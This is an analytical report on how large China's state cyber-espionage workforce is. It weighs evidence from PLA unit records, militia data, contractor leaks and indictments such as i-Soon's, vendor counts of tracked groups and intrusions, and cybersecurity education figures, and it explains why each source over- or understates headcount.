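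The figures of 130,000 in 2012 and 60,000 a decade later cover different groups, so the drop is not evidence of a cut in staff. The earlier figure covers a whole signals-intelligence department, while the later one covers an undefined "cyber workforce" across the PLA, which may leave out most of the listeners and linguists in the earlier total. Even if both figures are roughly right, they don't show whether the force grew.

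### What Costello could establish about the Cyberspace Force

Costello had far more public records to work with than Mandiant had for Unit 61398, but he was studying an entire arm of the PLA. He gave the unit number and headquarters address of each of the five regional bases, traced many of their components to earlier units and listed cities where they operate. He found the Operations Base's cyber units in Nanjing, Xiamen, Wuhan, Jinan, Kunming and Beijing, often in places where older reconnaissance bureaus had worked.

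He could not establish how many people worked at any of them, so he counted the offices under each base instead. The eastern base has about seven and a training group, the southern and northern bases have at least ten each, and the western base has at least eight, for a total of at least 35 offices in the four bases. For the central base, he found at least six units in Beijing and further sites elsewhere.

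Estimating a headcount from the 35 offices requires a typical office size, which no public record gives. The four bases would have 3,500 people in their offices if the average were 100, 17,500 if it were 500, and 35,000 if it were 1,000. These sizes are hypothetical, and they account for the entire tenfold spread in the totals. The figure of 60,000 for the whole PLA is compatible with the larger offices if the central base and the Operations Base are also large, but nothing in the records confirms it.

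Military grade does little to narrow the range. All five regional bases appear to hold the same grade, corps leader, yet the southern base has at least three more offices than the eastern one. A grade shows how senior a unit is and who can give it orders. Units of equal grade can have very different staffs, especially when one is technical and the other is made up of ordinary troops.

Costello still concluded that the expansion of China's technical intelligence and cyber forces over the previous decade was remarkable, but his evidence supports a more modest claim about facilities, responsibilities and reorganisation. A force can fill new buildings with staff from old ones, and a merger can create a large base without hiring anyone. Growth in personnel is plausible, but he did not have headcounts from two years to compare.

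### The 136 militia units

Cyber militias are even harder to size. Green used Chinese military journalism, research and mobilisation documents to build a deliberately partial dataset of 136 units from individual cases of militia activity. The dataset was meant to show which kinds of employer host the units, what work they do and roughly where they are. He described the result as a snapshot that required some extrapolation.

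The Chinese term for many of these units means a formation smaller than a battalion, such as a squad, platoon or company, which gives a rough sense of their size. The 136 units would have 1,360 members if they averaged ten people each, 4,080 if they averaged 30, and 13,600 if they averaged 100. These averages are illustrative, and the true total for China would be higher because the dataset is partial.

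Neither of the two best-known company units is typical enough to use as an average. Green identifies the one at Antiy as the largest single cyber militia unit in China and a national model for the others, so multiplying its membership by 136 would give far too high a total. Few employers have as many security specialists as Qihoo 360, which formed its unit with local mobilisation authorities. Most of the units have traditionally come from universities and state-owned companies, especially telecoms operators.

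Many members also do work that has little to do with hacking. In 2022 officials in Qihe county, Shandong, asked a local branch of China Mobile to form a platoon to maintain network equipment. A cyber militia unit in Gansu advertised for network engineers, but also for surveyors, electrical specialists and heavy machinery operators. In Nanxi, a militia captain approached a student about a single opening for a "cyber attacker", to be filled through a county competition, but the student replied that network attack was not really their field.

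Some units may exist mainly on paper. Provincial or county authorities set quotas, and local offices look for employers to meet them. Green found that in some cases an employer only has to be able to form a unit at short notice, so there may be no active members to count in peacetime. He also describes early units that local officials apparently created to satisfy political orders, without the money or training to make them useful. Reforms since then have brought better equipment and more regular exercises, but quotas still give officials a reason to report that a unit exists.

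Companies may also have a commercial reason to take part. A military commander in Hunan proposed offering lower taxes, easier loans and an advantage in government bidding to firms that organise detachments. It is unclear how widely the authorities have adopted such ideas. Where they have, the number of units might rise faster than the number of skilled people willing to serve, because an existing team of security engineers can become a militia unit without anyone new joining it.

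Militia members count towards surge capacity because their units are supposed to stay dispersed in peacetime and come together in war. In the military writings Green studied, the PLA, the MSS and the MPS form the core of China's offensive capability, with approved companies and technical teams in support. Counting militia members as standing operators would overstate the size of that core, because they spend most of the year doing other work.

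If 1,000 members each train or serve for ten days a year, they provide 10,000 days in total, about as much as 40 full-time employees working 250 days each. Counting all 1,000 in a peacetime headcount would overstate their contribution by a factor of 25. In a long war they might work full time, and 1,000 would then be much closer to the truth.

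## Sizing contractors from leaks, indictments and company records

Hacking contractors keep contracts, price lists and payslips, which are a better guide to their size than the floor area of a building. Outsiders rarely see these records. In February 2024, however, someone anonymously posted internal files from i-Soon, the company that had offered to train police hackers in Xinjiang, on the code-sharing website GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* counts 577 files. In March 2025, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. No other Chinese hacking contractor is as well documented, so i-Soon is the natural place to start when estimating the industry's size.

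Neither the I-Soon leak nor the indictment is fully reliable. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, by the security company HarfangLab, reports no sign of tampering in the leaked files, and other researchers matched details in them to known hacking campaigns. But the leaker could have held some files back, and many of those released are sales documents, which may exaggerate. No court has tested the indictment's allegations. The defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges, according to *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

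### Who worked at i-Soon

HarfangLab gives i-Soon roughly 70 employees. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV), quotes an i-Soon sales presentation that puts more than 70 people in the hacking teams alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* puts the whole company at over 100 employees "at certain times". These figures are consistent if i-Soon had about 70 people in its hacking teams and 30 or more managers, salespeople and clerks. The company may also have had 70 employees in total when it made the presentation and described all of them to customers as hackers.

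The presentation divides the hacking staff into a security research team, three penetration teams and a basic support team. BfV thinks the research team probably scouted targets and the support team handled technical problems during an operation. The penetration teams broke into networks, so their members most clearly count as operators. If we assume 10 to 15 people per penetration team, i-Soon had 30 to 45 operators, a far higher share of its staff than the 5 percent in the first section's hypothetical agency unit. A contractor can have a higher share because its customers choose many of the targets and employ their own people to read what it steals.

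Jobs also overlapped, so the number of operators depends on how an analyst counts people who did more than one. Prosecutors allege that Ma Li led the infrastructure support team and did some of the hacking herself, that Liang Guodong both hacked computers and acquired the servers and other infrastructure for it, and that the chief executive, Wu Haibo, obtained an internet domain the hackers used.

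Company records help locate contractors' staff but don't show how many there are. HarfangLab lists an i-Soon subsidiary in Chengdu, created in 2015, that did the research and penetration work, and later subsidiaries in Yunnan and Jiangsu that seem to have had mostly sales and technical support staff. BfV repeats a media report that i-Soon had offices in 32 other provinces, cities and regions. With 100 employees, i-Soon would have had about three people per office even if nobody worked at its Shanghai headquarters, so most of these offices can have been little more than sales desks, if they existed. An analyst who assumed a normal staff for each office would have overestimated the company's headcount several times over.

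Most technology staff in the Chengdu office earned 10,000 to 16,000 yuan a month (about $1,390 to $2,220), according to China Brief's account of a leaked payroll table for October 2022. Three people in the technology department earned up to 21,500 yuan, and support staff earned as little as 3,500. CPO Magazine reported that many of the hackers earned about $1,000 a month.

Prosecutors say that i-Soon generated tens of millions of dollars in revenue in about 2021, far more than these wages would account for. If the company had 100 employees on 13,000 yuan a month, its payroll would have been about $2.2 million a year, or 11 percent of a revenue of $20 million. The rest could have gone on managers' pay, profit, servers, subcontractors and tools bought from other companies. The revenue figure may also be inflated. Dividing a contractor's revenue by a typical Chinese salary would therefore greatly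 overstate its headcount. For i-Soon, it would give more than 900 employees.

The same executives estimated that revenue would reach about $75 million by 2025, which would have required growth of nearly 40 percent a year from $20 million in 2021. Yet in leaked chats described by Krebs on Security, the company's founders repeatedly discussed flagging sales and the need for more government contracts. The forecast reflects the executives' hopes and should not go into an estimate of the industry's size.

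### The 120 contracts

The leak includes a list of contracts signed by the Chengdu office. Natto Thoughts, a group of analysts who study China, sorted 120 of them by customer, and China Brief published the result. Police departments and bureaus signed 66, provincial and municipal arms of the MSS signed 22, and the PLA signed one, the only contract marked secret. The other 31 were with other government agencies, institutes, state-owned enterprises and universities.

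More than half of i-Soon's contracts were with the police, and about a quarter were with customers outside the security services. Some of the contracts in the second group may have involved no hacking. Krebs on Security noted that i-Soon also advertised anti-fraud work, security for companies and training. Employees who spent the year on such work may not belong in a headcount of the state cyber apparatus.

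Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that before the leak, the company's website listed the MPS itself, 11 provincial-level bureaus and some 40 municipal police departments as customers. This higher count is compatible with the prosecutors' because theirs is a minimum and companies have an incentive to advertise even their smallest past customers. The website is weak evidence that the ministry itself was a customer. HarfangLab found that i-Soon was a certified supplier to the ministry's cyber bureau, but certification only permits a company to sell, and Thompson found only provincial and local clients, which suggests that the ministry bought nothing.

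### What $20 million would buy

According to the indictment, i-Soon charged the MSS and MPS the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. Dividing revenue by price gives a rough ceiling on how many inboxes it sold. The calculation below assumes revenue of $20 million, the lowest figure consistent with "tens of millions", and varies the share that came from inboxes. Both the $20 million and the shares are illustrative.

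| Share of revenue from hacked inboxes | Inboxes at $75,000 each | Inboxes at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 270 | 2,000 |
| Half | 130 | 1,000 |
| A quarter | 70 | 500 |

The first row is too high because i-Soon also sold software, training and analysis of stolen data. China Brief reports that a platform for secretly extracting email cost 900,000 yuan ($125,000) a year, and one for monitoring and controlling Twitter accounts cost 700,000 yuan a year. i-Soon earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for data from other ministries, according to IT World Canada.

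Operator workload gives another check. If i-Soon had 30 to 45 operators, breaking into 2,000 inboxes a year would mean 44 to 67 each, or roughly one a week, while 270 would mean six to nine each. The company's written phishing rules, which prosecutors quote, told staff never to send messages in batches and to chat with a target before sending a link. One success a week would be fast for that method, especially since many attempts failed. In 2017, for example, i-Soon allegedly sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none.

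Breaking into a mail server is a much faster way to collect inboxes than phishing. Prosecutors say that i-Soon employees compromised a server belonging to a large American religious organisation and gained access to about 200 email addresses. At the listed prices, those inboxes would have been worth $2 million to $15 million. A police bureau seems unlikely to pay that much for one religious organisation's mail, so the list price probably applied to inboxes that customers requested individually. If so, one good intrusion could produce more inboxes than a year of phishing while adding little to revenue.

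Software sales also make the ceiling unreliable. A year's subscription to the email platform cost about as much as two to 12 hacked inboxes, so a bureau with many targets would save money by subscribing and using its own staff. In 2018 the MPS allegedly did this, using i-Soon's Gmail tool to get into the account of an employee at a Manhattan newspaper. Revenue from one subscription could therefore correspond to dozens of inboxes stolen by police officers.

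Inboxes are also a poor measure of i-Soon's most valuable thefts. The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) describes a spreadsheet of 80 overseas targets that the company appeared to have breached. The stolen data included 95.2 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and 3 terabytes of call logs from LG U Plus, a South Korean telecoms operator. HarfangLab cautions that i-Soon may have invented some of the successes in its marketing and that the leak probably omits many real victims. Even so, a company with perhaps 100 employees seems to have breached dozens of foreign organisations, mostly by phishing.

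### From one company to an industry

Estimating how many people work for contractors requires the number of companies and their average size. Nobody has published a reliable count of the companies, and one would be difficult to confirm without further leaks, according to China Brief. *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report from insider.gr, says Dakota Cary, by 2026 a China analyst at the security company SentinelOne, told Reuters that the number of firms offering specialised offensive services had soared over the previous decade, but he gave no total.

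The table assumes 200 or 500 companies, which is about six or 16 for each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments. Neither total is absurd, since the Sichuan government named i-Soon one of the province's "top 30 information security companies" in 2021, but nobody knows how many of the 30 did any hacking. The staff sizes come from i-Soon. The last two rows assume that half of all employees work on state hacking and that 40 percent of those are operators. That share falls between 30 operators in a company of 100 (30 percent) and 45 in a company of 70 (about 64 percent).

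| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 200 | 500 |
| Staff per company | 70 | 100 |
| All staff | 14,000 | 50,000 |
| Staff on state hacking work | 7,000 | 25,000 |
| Operators | 2,800 | 10,000 |

The higher case puts 50,000 people in contractors alone. That equals the total from the narrow reading of Wray's ratio, which presumably also covered the PLA and the MSS. If 50,000 is right, either Wray left out most contractor employees or the true ratio was far above 50 to 1. The estimates of hacking staff and operators are easier to reconcile with the other evidence, but they rest on the most assumptions.

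i-Soon's size may also mislead because analysts do not agree on whether it was large or small for its industry. BfV calls it medium-sized, while Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* describes it as a relatively small part of an extensive network of private contractors. The average also depends on a few large companies that might be nothing like i-Soon. Suppose that 190 companies have 20 employees each and 10 have 500. The industry would then employ 8,800 people, and neither the typical company nor the average of 44 would look like i-Soon.

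Contractors also work for each other, so analysts can easily count the same money twice. The Record reported that agencies' contracts often pass through subcontractors and third parties. i-Soon and Chengdu 404, a company whose employees the United States indicted in 2020, were partners, competitors and opponents in court, and one probably worked as the other's subcontractor. If a bureau pays one company $1 million and that company pays a subcontractor $600,000, adding their revenues gives $1.6 million for $1 million of work. Analysts can also count employees twice if they combine staff lists from different years, because people move between companies. Krebs on Security quotes Mei Danowski, the analyst behind Natto Thoughts, as saying that companies constantly poach each other's staff and tools.

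A contractor can also sell one team's work many times. Prosecutors say that MSS and MPS bureaus sometimes operate independently and that i-Soon sold its products to several of them. If all 43 bureaus had subscribed to the email platform, they would have paid about $5.4 million a year for something i-Soon built once. An estimate based on spending would then count one platform as 43 separate capabilities. Some spending may have bought no extra capability, since leaked chats suggest that i-Soon and Chengdu 404 executives fixed bids at the expense of their government customers.

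Skills within these companies are also uneven. i-Soon advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but HarfangLab concluded that it could not develop exploits itself and had trouble obtaining malware. In one chat, staff hoped to receive flaws that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, and that the ministry shared with selected provinces. They recognised that they lacked the resources to turn these flaws into reliable exploits and decided to wait for other people's versions. If most contractors resemble i-Soon, a contractor workforce of 14,000 might include very few vulnerability researchers. But companies that hide their best work, or haven't had a leak, might look different, and one leak isn't enough to tell which kind is more common.

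### Nanjing Xinjiuwei and its partners

In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that officials had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter (*Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms*, 2026). QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and networks and could exploit them. QTRouter relayed attackers' traffic through hijacked devices and rented servers to hide where it came from. The operator was another contractor, Nanjing Xinjiuwei, whose customers included the MSS and the PLA (Greig, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, 2026). The FBI said the company also had customers outside the government.

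The most useful document for sizing is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published the same day by the FBI, the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF). QTFY is the hackers' name for themselves. According to the advisory, Nanjing Xinjiuwei dates from 2018, and its hackers include former PLA members who use their contacts to win contracts and subcontracts. They also buy and sell exploits and access to victims' networks in freelance markets.

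In June 2026, the agencies said the company's business partners included two MSS units, a branch of the MSS's software evaluation centre, a provincial environmental office and five private companies. One of the MSS units, Unit 9086 in Guangxi, had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019, so i-Soon's 120 contracts came from fewer than 120 customers. The other, Unit 0718, had dealt with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, a company associated with Salt Typhoon, a group known for breaking into telecoms networks. These overlaps show that the same MSS units use several contractors.

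A count of hacking companies depends on whether it includes private partners such as Nanjing Xinjiuwei's five. One of them describes itself as a specialist in industrial internet security. Another won a bid to build a tool for analysing large data sets, and a third was a finalist or winner in at least six projects for a military university that called for radio hardware and software. An analyst could count Nanjing Xinjiuwei and its partners as one hacking company or as six. If an estimate of 500 companies included every such partner, and every network were this size, only about 83 of the 500 would be companies like Nanjing Xinjiuwei.

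The intrusion record is no more useful for estimating staff numbers than the count of HAFNIUM's victims was. On one day in 2024, QScan processed more than two million scanning and penetration-testing tasks, using a library of over 200 exploits. That May, the hackers used a flaw in a security product to steal data from more than 300 organisations. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the hackers exploited devices in more than 130 countries, which is evidence of how widely people install insecure routers and cameras.

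Intruders outside Nanjing Xinjiuwei also used its tools. The advisory reports signs that Chinese government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan used QTRouter alongside the company's own staff. Another tracked group, Flax Typhoon, leased a network of hundreds of thousands of infected devices to government customers until the FBI disabled it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA* (2026). A contractor that rents out infrastructure can increase the capacity of many agencies without hiring more operators.

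### What the contracts reveal about MSS spending

The MSS does not publish its budget, and estimates of its spending based on contractors' income depend almost entirely on the method. If every company earned $20 million a year, as i-Soon did in the example above, 200 companies would take in $4 billion and 500 would take in $10 billion. Estimating from wages instead, at 13,000 yuan a month for each employee, gives payrolls of about $300 million for 14,000 people and $1.1 billion for 50,000. The highest figure is more than 30 times the lowest, and all of them include work for customers other than the MSS.

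The MSS accounted for 22 of the 120 contracts at i-Soon's Chengdu office, or 18 percent. Applying that share to the figures above would put the ministry's spending on contractors between about $55 million and $1.8 billion a year. The share is unreliable because it counts contracts rather than their value and comes from one office of one company that sold mainly to the police. The estimate would also exclude officers' salaries and front companies such as Hainan Xiandun.

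The contracts are better evidence of who spends the money. Provincial and municipal bureaus signed them, often for similar products, which suggests that much of the spending comes from local budgets. If a figure for the ministry's headquarters ever became public, it could leave out a large part of the total, and the same would apply to the police.

Inferences about staff from contractor spending also depend on why the bureaus hire contractors. China Brief interprets the practice as a sign that the security agencies have limited staff. That is plausible, particularly for the low-level work that Thompson found in the i-Soon files, such as breaking into email and phone systems in Thailand and Malaysia. But agencies with plenty of staff could still prefer contractors. They are cheap, and prosecutors allege that the MSS and MPS used private companies to obscure their own involvement. If the main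 reason is a staff shortage, contractors replace officers the state could not hire, and their growth may be a poor guide to the total demand for hackers. If the main reason is deniability, the bureaus may keep large hacking staffs that never appear in a contractor's files.

Another leak might help distinguish between these explanations, but China has made the evidence harder to obtain. BfV reported that one of the Chinese government's first responses to the i-Soon leak was to extend its secrecy law to data about government contracts.

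## Counting tracked groups and detected intrusions

While contractors' files describe hackers from the employer's side, security companies see them from the victims' side, because their software runs on customers' computers and their staff investigate break-ins. They publish counts of the hacking groups linked to China and of the intrusions or alerts they trace to those groups. These counts are based on observed activity, but estimating the number of hackers from them would also require knowing how many people work behind each group name and how many intrusions go unnoticed.

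### From an intrusion to a named group

Intruders leave traces, such as malicious code, the addresses of the servers they used and the commands they typed. Analysts compare these with traces from earlier cases. When enough match, analysts treat the intrusions as the work of one actor, called a tracked group.

CrowdStrike, one of the largest of these companies, gives a set of linked intrusions a code name only when it is fairly sure who is responsible. Until then it calls the set an activity cluster, according to *Unconstrained Actors*, the testimony its head of counter-adversary operations gave to a House committee (Meyers, 2025). The last word of the code name gives the country or motive, with PANDA for China, BEAR for Russia and SPIDER for organised crime.

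The rule can delay a name for years. CrowdStrike's podcast episode *LIMINAL PANDA and the Implications of Global Telco Targeting* (2024) covers a group that has attacked telecoms companies since at least 2020. CrowdStrike had tracked the group for over three years before announcing its name in November 2024. A new PANDA can therefore add one to the total even if China has added no hackers.

Meyers (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that month that CrowdStrike tracked 63 PANDAs, 31 of them recently observed. In January 2025 he told the House committee that it tracked 64, 20 of them recently observed. Both times he added that many other clusters had likely but less certain links to China. CrowdStrike's total for all countries and criminal gangs reached 281 by the end of 2025, including 24 groups it named that year. PANDAs made up about a quarter of the total at the start of 2025. If a quarter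 of the new groups were also Chinese, there would now be about 70 PANDAs.

Malachiński's *The hidden network*, published by the French security company Orange Cyberdefense, maps more than 300 entities as of October 2024. They include government bodies, companies and universities, all listed for their connections to China's hacking system, whether or not anyone has traced an intrusion to them. The map has nearly five times as many entries as CrowdStrike's list, but the totals do not contradict each other because CrowdStrike counts patterns of intrusion rather than organisations.

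### One employer with three names, and one name with 13 companies

i-Soon shows how poorly group names match employers. Recorded Future linked the company to three groups that researchers had been tracking separately: RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. Anyone who took each group for a separate organisation would have counted three employers where there was one small company. i-Soon also had three penetration teams, but that may be a coincidence, since the three groups could equally reflect different customers, tools or periods.

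CrowdStrike's scheme allows for this. Meyers says its code names let the company track several actors from one institution and keep up with reorganisations. The latter is useful for units such as the PLA's former Sixth Bureau in Wuhan, which Costello found under two unit numbers. Malachiński identifies the older number, 61726, with a group called Circuit Panda, and that name can stay the same when the PLA renumbers the unit.

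Errors also run the other way. APT40, the group behind the front company Hainan Xiandun, had 13 front companies with similar names and the same registrants or addresses. Anyone who counted each company as a separate organisation would have counted one group 13 times. Malachiński also reports that Unit 61726 allegedly used Wuhan University's facilities to attack targets in Taiwan, so an investigator who traced the traffic to its source could have blamed the university.

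Shared tools and access make groups harder to separate. i-Soon obtained an exploit for the messaging service QQ from a competitor, NoSugarTech, and an analyst who relied on that exploit to identify the intruder could have counted the two companies as one group. TrendAI's *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* describes "Premier Pass-as-a-Service", in which a group skips the initial break-in by using access that another actor provides. The victim's network then contains traces of two groups from what looks like one intrusion.

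Adding different companies' lists together would count many groups more than once. The telecoms hackers whom CrowdStrike calls OPERATOR PANDA are known elsewhere as Salt Typhoon. Bill (2026), a malware researcher at the security company Darktrace, lists Earth Estries as another name for Salt Typhoon. Even these names may not be exact synonyms, since Meyers wrote only that OPERATOR PANDA's activity "broadly aligns" with what others track as Salt Typhoon.

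### How much activity reaches the count

A simple model describes what happens between a hacker's work and a company's annual report:

recorded activity = real activity × chance of detection × chance of attribution

Suppose Chinese hackers carry out 1,000 intrusions in a year, security companies detect 30 percent of them, and analysts correctly attribute half of those to China. The record will contain 150 intrusions attributed to China. It would contain the same number if there were 3,000 intrusions, companies detected 10 percent, and analysts still attributed half of those to China. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because calculating it would require a count of the intrusions that everyone missed.

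Some intrusions go unnoticed for years, and no count includes them during that time. In 2025 researchers found that Weaver Ant, a Chinese-linked group, had been inside an Asian telecoms provider's network for more than four years, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Long stays also weaken the link between the number of new intrusions and the hackers' workload. Hackers who start 100 intrusions a year and stay four years in each have 400 under way at once, as do hackers who start 1,200 a year and stay four months in each. A company that counted new intrusions would record 12 times as many for the second group.

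Chinese groups may also be getting harder to detect. Meyers describes a shift from phishing emails to exploiting flaws in firewalls, gateways and similar equipment at the edge of a network, where outside security companies have less visibility. CrowdStrike (2026) said that 40 percent of the vulnerabilities Chinese-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in such devices, which typically lack thorough monitoring. As more groups adopt this method, the detection rate could fall while the number of intrusions rises.

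Counting only incidents with suspected state links removes more cases. New Zealand's cyber security agency suspected such links in 86 of the 369 potentially nationally significant incidents it recorded in the year to June 2026, or 23 percent, according to *China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article on the agency's annual report. The agency named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and called China the most persistent and capable. The other 283 incidents presumably include a lot of ordinary crime, but some may be state intrusions that nobody could identify as such. Trellix's *The CyberThreat Report* (2026) points out that state hackers and criminals often imitate each other.

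### A 38 percent rise and a 41 percent fall

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* found that Chinese-linked activity rose 38 percent in 2025. Trellix, another security company, found that it fell 41.4 percent between April and September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The two companies measured different things at different times, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

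| | CrowdStrike | Trellix |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–December 2025 | April–September 2026 |
| Change in Chinese-linked activity | Up 38 percent | Down 41.4 percent |
| What it counts | Intrusions | Detections of files, web addresses and other indicators |
| Compared with | 2024 | Not stated in Infosecurity Magazine's account |

The periods do not overlap, so both results could be correct. Chinese hackers may have been busier in 2025 and quieter in mid-2026. The units also differ. An intrusion is a whole break-in, while Trellix records a detection whenever one of its products spots a suspicious indicator. If one infected computer tried to contact a known malicious server every hour and Trellix's software logged each attempt, it would produce about 720 detections in a month. Intruders who logged in with a stolen password might produce none. CrowdStrike found that 82 percent of its detections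 in 2025, across all attackers, involved no malware, up from 51 percent in 2020. If Chinese groups followed that trend, intrusions could rise while detections of malicious files fell.

The model also shows that the 41.4 percent fall establishes little about real activity. The table assumes that Trellix previously detected 30 percent of Chinese activity, an illustrative figure, and that its chance of attributing that activity stayed the same.

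| New detection rate | Change in real activity that would produce a 41.4 percent fall |
|---|---|
| 30 percent (unchanged) | Down 41 percent |
| 25 percent | Down 30 percent |
| 17.6 percent | None |
| 15 percent | Up 17 percent |
| 10 percent | Up 76 percent |

A drop in the detection rate from 30 to 17.6 percent would explain the whole fall. Similarly, an improvement in detection from 30 to about 41 percent would produce CrowdStrike's rise without any increase in hacking.

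Trellix's researchers cautioned that the decline might come from changes in targets, infrastructure or what they could see, and that "lower detection levels do not necessarily mean a lower threat". They also suggested that Chinese intelligence priorities might have shifted, for example towards Western battlefield technology. Detections of Chinese activity were still well above those of Russian and Iranian activity.

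The fall also followed an unusual peak. Trellix had reported that Chinese detections rose 88 percent, to more than 1.4 million, between October 2025 and March 2026. If both changes are relative to the preceding six months, detections went from about 740,000 to 1.4 million and back to about 820,000, which is 10 percent higher than a year earlier. Trellix attributed the peak to Chinese groups taking advantage of the conflict between Israel, the United States and Iran. But in the same six months, its Russian detections rose 70 percent and it reported 77 percent more Iranian activity. These similar increases could mean that the conflict affected activity from all three countries, or that Trellix's collection improved.

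The 88 percent and the 41.4 percent may not describe the same series. Trellix counted about 565,000 detections of advanced state-linked groups worldwide in those six months, far fewer than its 1.4 million detections for China alone. The larger figure must therefore cover a broader category of Chinese activity, and the later fall could refer to either category. Trellix calls its data a "sample of convenience" that leaves out whatever evaded detection.

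CrowdStrike's figures need similar care. The company attributes a large increase in the cloud intrusions it identified to both the attackers and its own hunting teams, so its count depends partly on how hard it searches. New customers would also raise the count, and the company does not mention adjusting for them in its summary of the 38 percent figure.

An earlier CrowdStrike figure may exaggerate growth for a different reason. Meyers testified that Chinese-linked intrusions rose 150 percent "across all sectors on average" in 2024, but only 50 percent in the three sectors that Chinese groups attack most: government, technology and telecoms. If the 150 percent is an average of each sector's growth rate, sectors with few intrusions count as much as sectors with many. For example, if intrusions rose 50 percent in three sectors that started with 100 each, and 193 percent in seven that started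 with 10 each, the average growth rate would be 150 percent, but total intrusions would rise by only 77 percent.

### What the counts can support

Group counts are good evidence of breadth. At least 20 Chinese-linked groups were active around the end of 2024, and some targeted the same industry. For example, OPERATOR PANDA and LIMINAL PANDA both broke into telecoms networks.

These counts also help to show changes in tools and methods. CrowdStrike named seven PANDAs that exploited flaws in devices at the edge of networks in 2025, which suggests that the method had spread well beyond one team. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) saw two of the seven, VAULT PANDA and GENESIS PANDA, launch attacks within 24 hours of a flaw's disclosure. Orange Cyberdefense's alerts also point to heavy use of zero-days. In 2023 and 2024 it issued more than 35 advisories and updates about zero-days that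 Chinese groups were exploiting, and these made up 41 percent of its most serious alerts. The number of separate flaws is probably lower, since the total includes updates.

Within one company's data, shifts in targets are easier to trust than changes in the total. CrowdStrike recorded an 85 percent rise in Chinese-linked targeting of logistics companies in 2025, compared with 38 percent across all sectors. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*, summarising another CrowdStrike report, gives rises of 30 percent for telecoms and 20 percent for finance. Better detection would tend to raise the figures for every sector, so it would not explain why logistics rose so much faster than finance, although a sudden gain in logistics customers could.

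These counts can't be converted into a headcount. If the 100 or so people at i-Soon were behind three groups, each group had about 33 people, and 64 groups of that size would employ about 2,100. If each group instead had 2,000 people, Mandiant's figure for one of Unit 61398's buildings, the 64 would employ 128,000. The number of recently observed PANDAs also fell from 31 to 20 in nine weeks over the winter, which at 2,000 people each would implausibly mean that 22,000 hackers had stopped work.

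Intrusion counts give equally strange estimates of staff numbers. Taken at face value, CrowdStrike's increases for 2024 and 2025 put intrusions at about 3.5 times the 2023 level. If staff had grown at the same rate, the 50,000 hackers implied by a narrow reading of Wray's ratio in 2023 would have become more than 170,000 by the end of 2025. Trellix's figure, read the same way, would then mean that China had lost about 70,000 of them by the following September.

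## What China's training of cybersecurity talent says about its hacking force

Another way to estimate the number of Chinese hackers is to start with the universities, competitions and training centres that supply recruits. China publishes a lot about these because it wants students and employers to use them. But many of the people it trains go on to protect banks, power companies and government offices, and there is no published figure for the share who hack for the state.

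### Universities and graduates

China made cybersecurity a primary academic discipline in 2015. It has since standardised degree courses, as Cary described in 2022 testimony to the U.S.-China Commission. By 2025, 792 universities and colleges taught the subject, 27.1 percent of the national total, according to *The Global Cybersecurity Talent Gap Has Reached 4.8 Million* (CCTV News, 2025), which summarised a report backed by the industry ministry.

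The government has also designated 11 universities as leading cybersecurity schools, seven in 2017 and four in 2019. Ten are civilian, and the other is the PLA's Information Engineering University, which is now part of the Cyberspace Force. Its graduates presumably go mostly into the military, but the university also helps shape civilian teaching. It was a deputy editor of Beihang University's *2026 Report on the Practical Skills of Cybersecurity Talent* (2026), which is aimed at government offices, state companies and universities.

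The most widely quoted figure for cybersecurity graduates is about 30,000 a year. It comes from the Chinese Ministry of Education's *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents*, where "live-fire" means able to work on real systems. A group of universities and one security company wrote the paper under the supervision of a ministry committee. The figure is a count of people trained rather than a target, but it is probably out of date. Across 792 institutions, 30,000 graduates would average only 38 each. Assuming an average of 100, the total would be about 80,000.

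Many graduates are not ready to carry out hacking operations. CCTV News reported that 91.3 percent of the institutions had built training rooms, but only 52.4 percent had enough practical projects. The 2022 white paper reported that employers had to retrain the people they hired.

### The Wuhan centre

Most of the figures given for the National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan, which is often cited as proof of China's ambitions, are plans. *China's National Cybersecurity Center*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 40-square-kilometre campus that China began building in 2017. The campus has seven centres for research, training and new companies, two laboratories that work for the government, and a National Cybersecurity School. A Communist Party committee oversees it.

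The school's first class had 1,300 students, who were due to graduate in 2022, according to CSET's *What China's Vast New Cybersecurity Center Tells Us About Beijing's Ambitions*. Officials hoped for 2,500 graduates a year but set no clear date for reaching that number. Even if the school has reached it, that is only about 8 percent of the white paper's national figure for graduates.

The centre's training arm was meant to handle a larger number, offering courses and certificates to about 6,000 professionals a month, or 72,000 a year. That figure is planned capacity, and it might count someone who took three courses three times. Because these professionals already work in the field, training them could make the workforce more skilled without making it larger.

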